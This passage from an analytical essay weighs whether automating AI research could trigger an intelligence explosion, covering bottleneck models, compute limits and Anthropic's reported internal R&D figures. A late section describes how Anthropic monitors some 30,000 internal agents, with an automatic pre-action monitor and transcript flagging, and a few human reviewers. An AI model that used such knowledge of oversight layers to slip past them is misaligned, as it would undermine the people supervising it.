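Jones's best evidence for θ is a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They examined how research results vary with the people who work on them in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Their estimates of θ were negative in every field, with a median of about −1. The study compared people rather than machines. Jones says the same principles apply to both, but θ may not stay the same over a range that extends from ordinary differences between colleagues to a machine of infinite ability.

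He also supports this with Amdahl's law, the computer science rule that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time. This corresponds to a θ of −1. He adds that in many projects a mistake in one critical task ruins everything, as in Kremer's O-ring model, and that this implies a θ of 0 or less.

The argument from past inventions is weaker. Jones says that his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. He concludes that θ must be low. But if that calculation took only 1% of economists' budgets before computers, making it infinitely fast would have sped up economics by only about 12%, even with a θ of −0.1. The example shows that speeding up one narrow task isn't enough to speed up a whole field by much, but this is consistent with both strong and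 weak bottlenecks.

Jones recommends estimating the three quantities separately for each field. His model allows for huge gains in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is almost all of the work, but the gains may be modest in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of it. This prediction is close to the record-and-test forecast, and it fits the contrast between OpenAI's work in mathematics and the novices' work in the biology laboratory.

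### Ideas that become harder to find

All of these figures are for the first effect of better AI. Later effects depend on whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) examines this question in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the evidence, steady growth in these industries requires more and more research effort.

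Suppose a field has to double its research effort every time its technology becomes twice as good, to keep improving at the same percentage rate. If AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten, the technology will at first improve ten times as fast. By the time it is ten times better, the rate will be back where it started. The field will have gained a great deal, but a single increase in intelligence won't have sped up its progress permanently.

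Jones adds that the bottlenecks may occur at two levels, with slow tasks holding back a field of research and slow fields then holding back the economy. If AI made software almost free but did little to help build houses or care for the old, housing and care would take up a growing share of spending and largely determine overall growth.

A modest speed-up would still matter. At 1.8% growth a year, living standards would be about 15 times today's after 150 years. Jones compares this with 2.6% growth, the rate the 1.44-fold speed-up would give. Living standards would then be about 47 times today's. So the cooperative production account can be right about the limits without implying that AI is unimportant.

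### Why software research may be different

Good's argument requires only that AI research itself escape these limits. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that it might, because better software can make AI more capable without new factories or chips. Forethought estimates that about every six months, software improvements halve the computing a language model needs to achieve the same result.

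If AI could do all the work of an AI company's researchers, the company could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips each time its software became twice as efficient. If doubling the research effort then more than doubled the software's efficiency, each doubling would arrive sooner than the last, but if it less than doubled efficiency, progress would slow down. Forethought concluded from recent history that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would mean that progress would speed up.

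The effect could be dramatic. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings would fit into

6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months.

Nothing real can do this. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives one reason, which is that a company needs some time to improve an AI system and use it to improve the next. Growth can't become infinite unless that time quickly approaches zero. If a doubling always took at least a month, because the company has to train and test something, the doublings in the example would stop speeding up after about 26 months and settle at one a month. That would still multiply efficiency by about 4,000 in a year, so growth could be extremely fast even if testing time kept it from becoming infinite.

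Experiments also need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs. The rest went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the supply of chips stays the same, each has half as much computing for experiments. More efficient software should reduce the computing each experiment needs, as Forethought argues in reply. But there is evidence that some improvements help large models much more than small ones, so trials on small models may not show what works at full size. Rocketdyne had the same trouble when injectors based on the H-1's didn't work in the much bigger F-1.

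Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

Faster software research might also leave most other fields behind. AI could become much better at whatever a computer can check quickly, including its own code, while improving more slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a general one. But progress in one field could also speed up others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this effect, along with higher output paying for more research.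 In its simple simulation, complete automation of software research with only 5% automation elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, which may not hold if the final tasks are the hardest to automate, as the cooperative production account predicts.

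### Whether human history binds AI

Someone who expects large returns could accept all the evidence from Tasmania, the Wrights and Apollo and still deny that much of it applies to AI. People needed traditions, schools and drawing offices partly because they die, forget, copy badly and can each learn only a small part of what others know. An AI system can copy a record perfectly in seconds. A company can run thousands of instances of the same system, which start with the same knowledge and don't compete for jobs. These instances can also simulate some tests instead of building anything.

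This is a strong objection, particularly to arguments that rely on how slowly people learn from one another. In Henrich's model, the copying loss would be zero for an exact digital copy, so a small group of machines would never lose a technique the way the Tasmanians lost bone tools. Jones notes that human researchers become narrower as knowledge accumulates, because each can master only a shrinking share of it, and that AI may overcome this. Thousands of AI instances can also learn what others have measured without waiting for letters.

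But if perfect copies all think alike, the scatter in their results is also zero, and in the model adding more copies brings no improvement. If ten scientists each have an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, but for ten copies that make identical choices it is still only 20%. Companies can add variety by giving the copies different instructions or letting them choose partly at random, but it is unclear how much this helps when they all learned from the same data.

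Copying records also can't recover what nobody wrote down, such as the F-1 welders' methods, or show which of several conflicting figures is right, a problem the Wrights faced with the air-pressure coefficient. AI systems might eventually fill some of these gaps by noticing patterns that people missed, but in other cases somebody will have to repeat the work.

Simulation has a similar limit, since a simulator contains only what its makers know or assume. Existing knowledge was enough for Houbolt's calculation but not for predicting how the flame inside an F-1 would behave. Eyles's simulator could not reveal the problem with the throttle delay because it modelled that delay incorrectly. A more intelligent AI could build better simulators and might know when to distrust them, but it would still have to check them against measurements.

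The objection therefore succeeds against only some of the historical evidence. Human history is a poor guide to how fast AI systems can share existing knowledge or how many can work together, but it is a better guide to how often new machines fail for reasons nobody had thought of. AI could reduce such failures, perhaps by a lot, by reasoning more carefully. No historical case shows by how much, because nobody has built a rocket with engineers far more intelligent than von Braun's or Korolev's.

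### How strong the feedback is now

Since AI already helps with AI research, it should be possible to measure whether AI progress is speeding up further progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or chips. They multiply three numbers: how much software progress comes from extra research effort, how much research effort comes from more capable AI, and how much capability comes from better software. If the product is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

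They take the first number to be 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Making software about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to the score. The calculation then requires each extra point to raise research effort by at least

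1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15, or 15%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). The researchers think even this is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and engineers' work is only one input to research.

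However, this conclusion depends heavily on the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of building a model is counted. If research effort still triples, the first number rises from 1 to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the engineers' 9% would exceed. If the engineers were really only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% a point, below both thresholds. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the effect of each point has probably been rising.

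In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the researchers call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right. The best available estimate is that AI research isn't yet accelerating under its own power, but plausible changes to the inputs reverse that conclusion.

### What the AI companies report

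In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, the company rated its research tasks on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

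It would be a mistake to put the 26% into Jones's model, which would give a maximum speed-up of about four times. People still supervise this work, so their part of it could remain a bottleneck, and Claude is not infinitely productive. The figure also describes the work Anthropic does now, which may include many experiments that people would not have bothered to run themselves.

Anthropic measured all of this itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The rise from under 1% to 26% is large enough that it probably reflects some real change, but the exact figures deserve little weight until others can reproduce them.

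Measures closer to finished research show smaller gains. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The engineers estimated that their productivity had risen fourfold, and technical workers in a wider METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. These figures come from different groups and periods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the cooperative production account predicts this pattern. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, and that the company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law.

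Supervising the agents could become another bottleneck. Around 30,000 of them work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to Raj. An automatic monitor checks their actions before they take them, and a separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. Only about 50 of these reach a person. Anthropic could speed up the work by checking less, but it would then know less about what its agents were doing.

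Some evidence also supports the ability account's forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared Claude models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked this sort of judgement. If AI's judgement keeps improving, AI could take over tasks that now look like permanent bottlenecks. But choosing well at one point in a project that people have set up is easier than deciding which project is worth starting.

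Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is insufficient to forecast how automated AI research will develop, and that nearly all of it depends on what companies choose to release. METR later had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That evidence might not have settled the argument, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.
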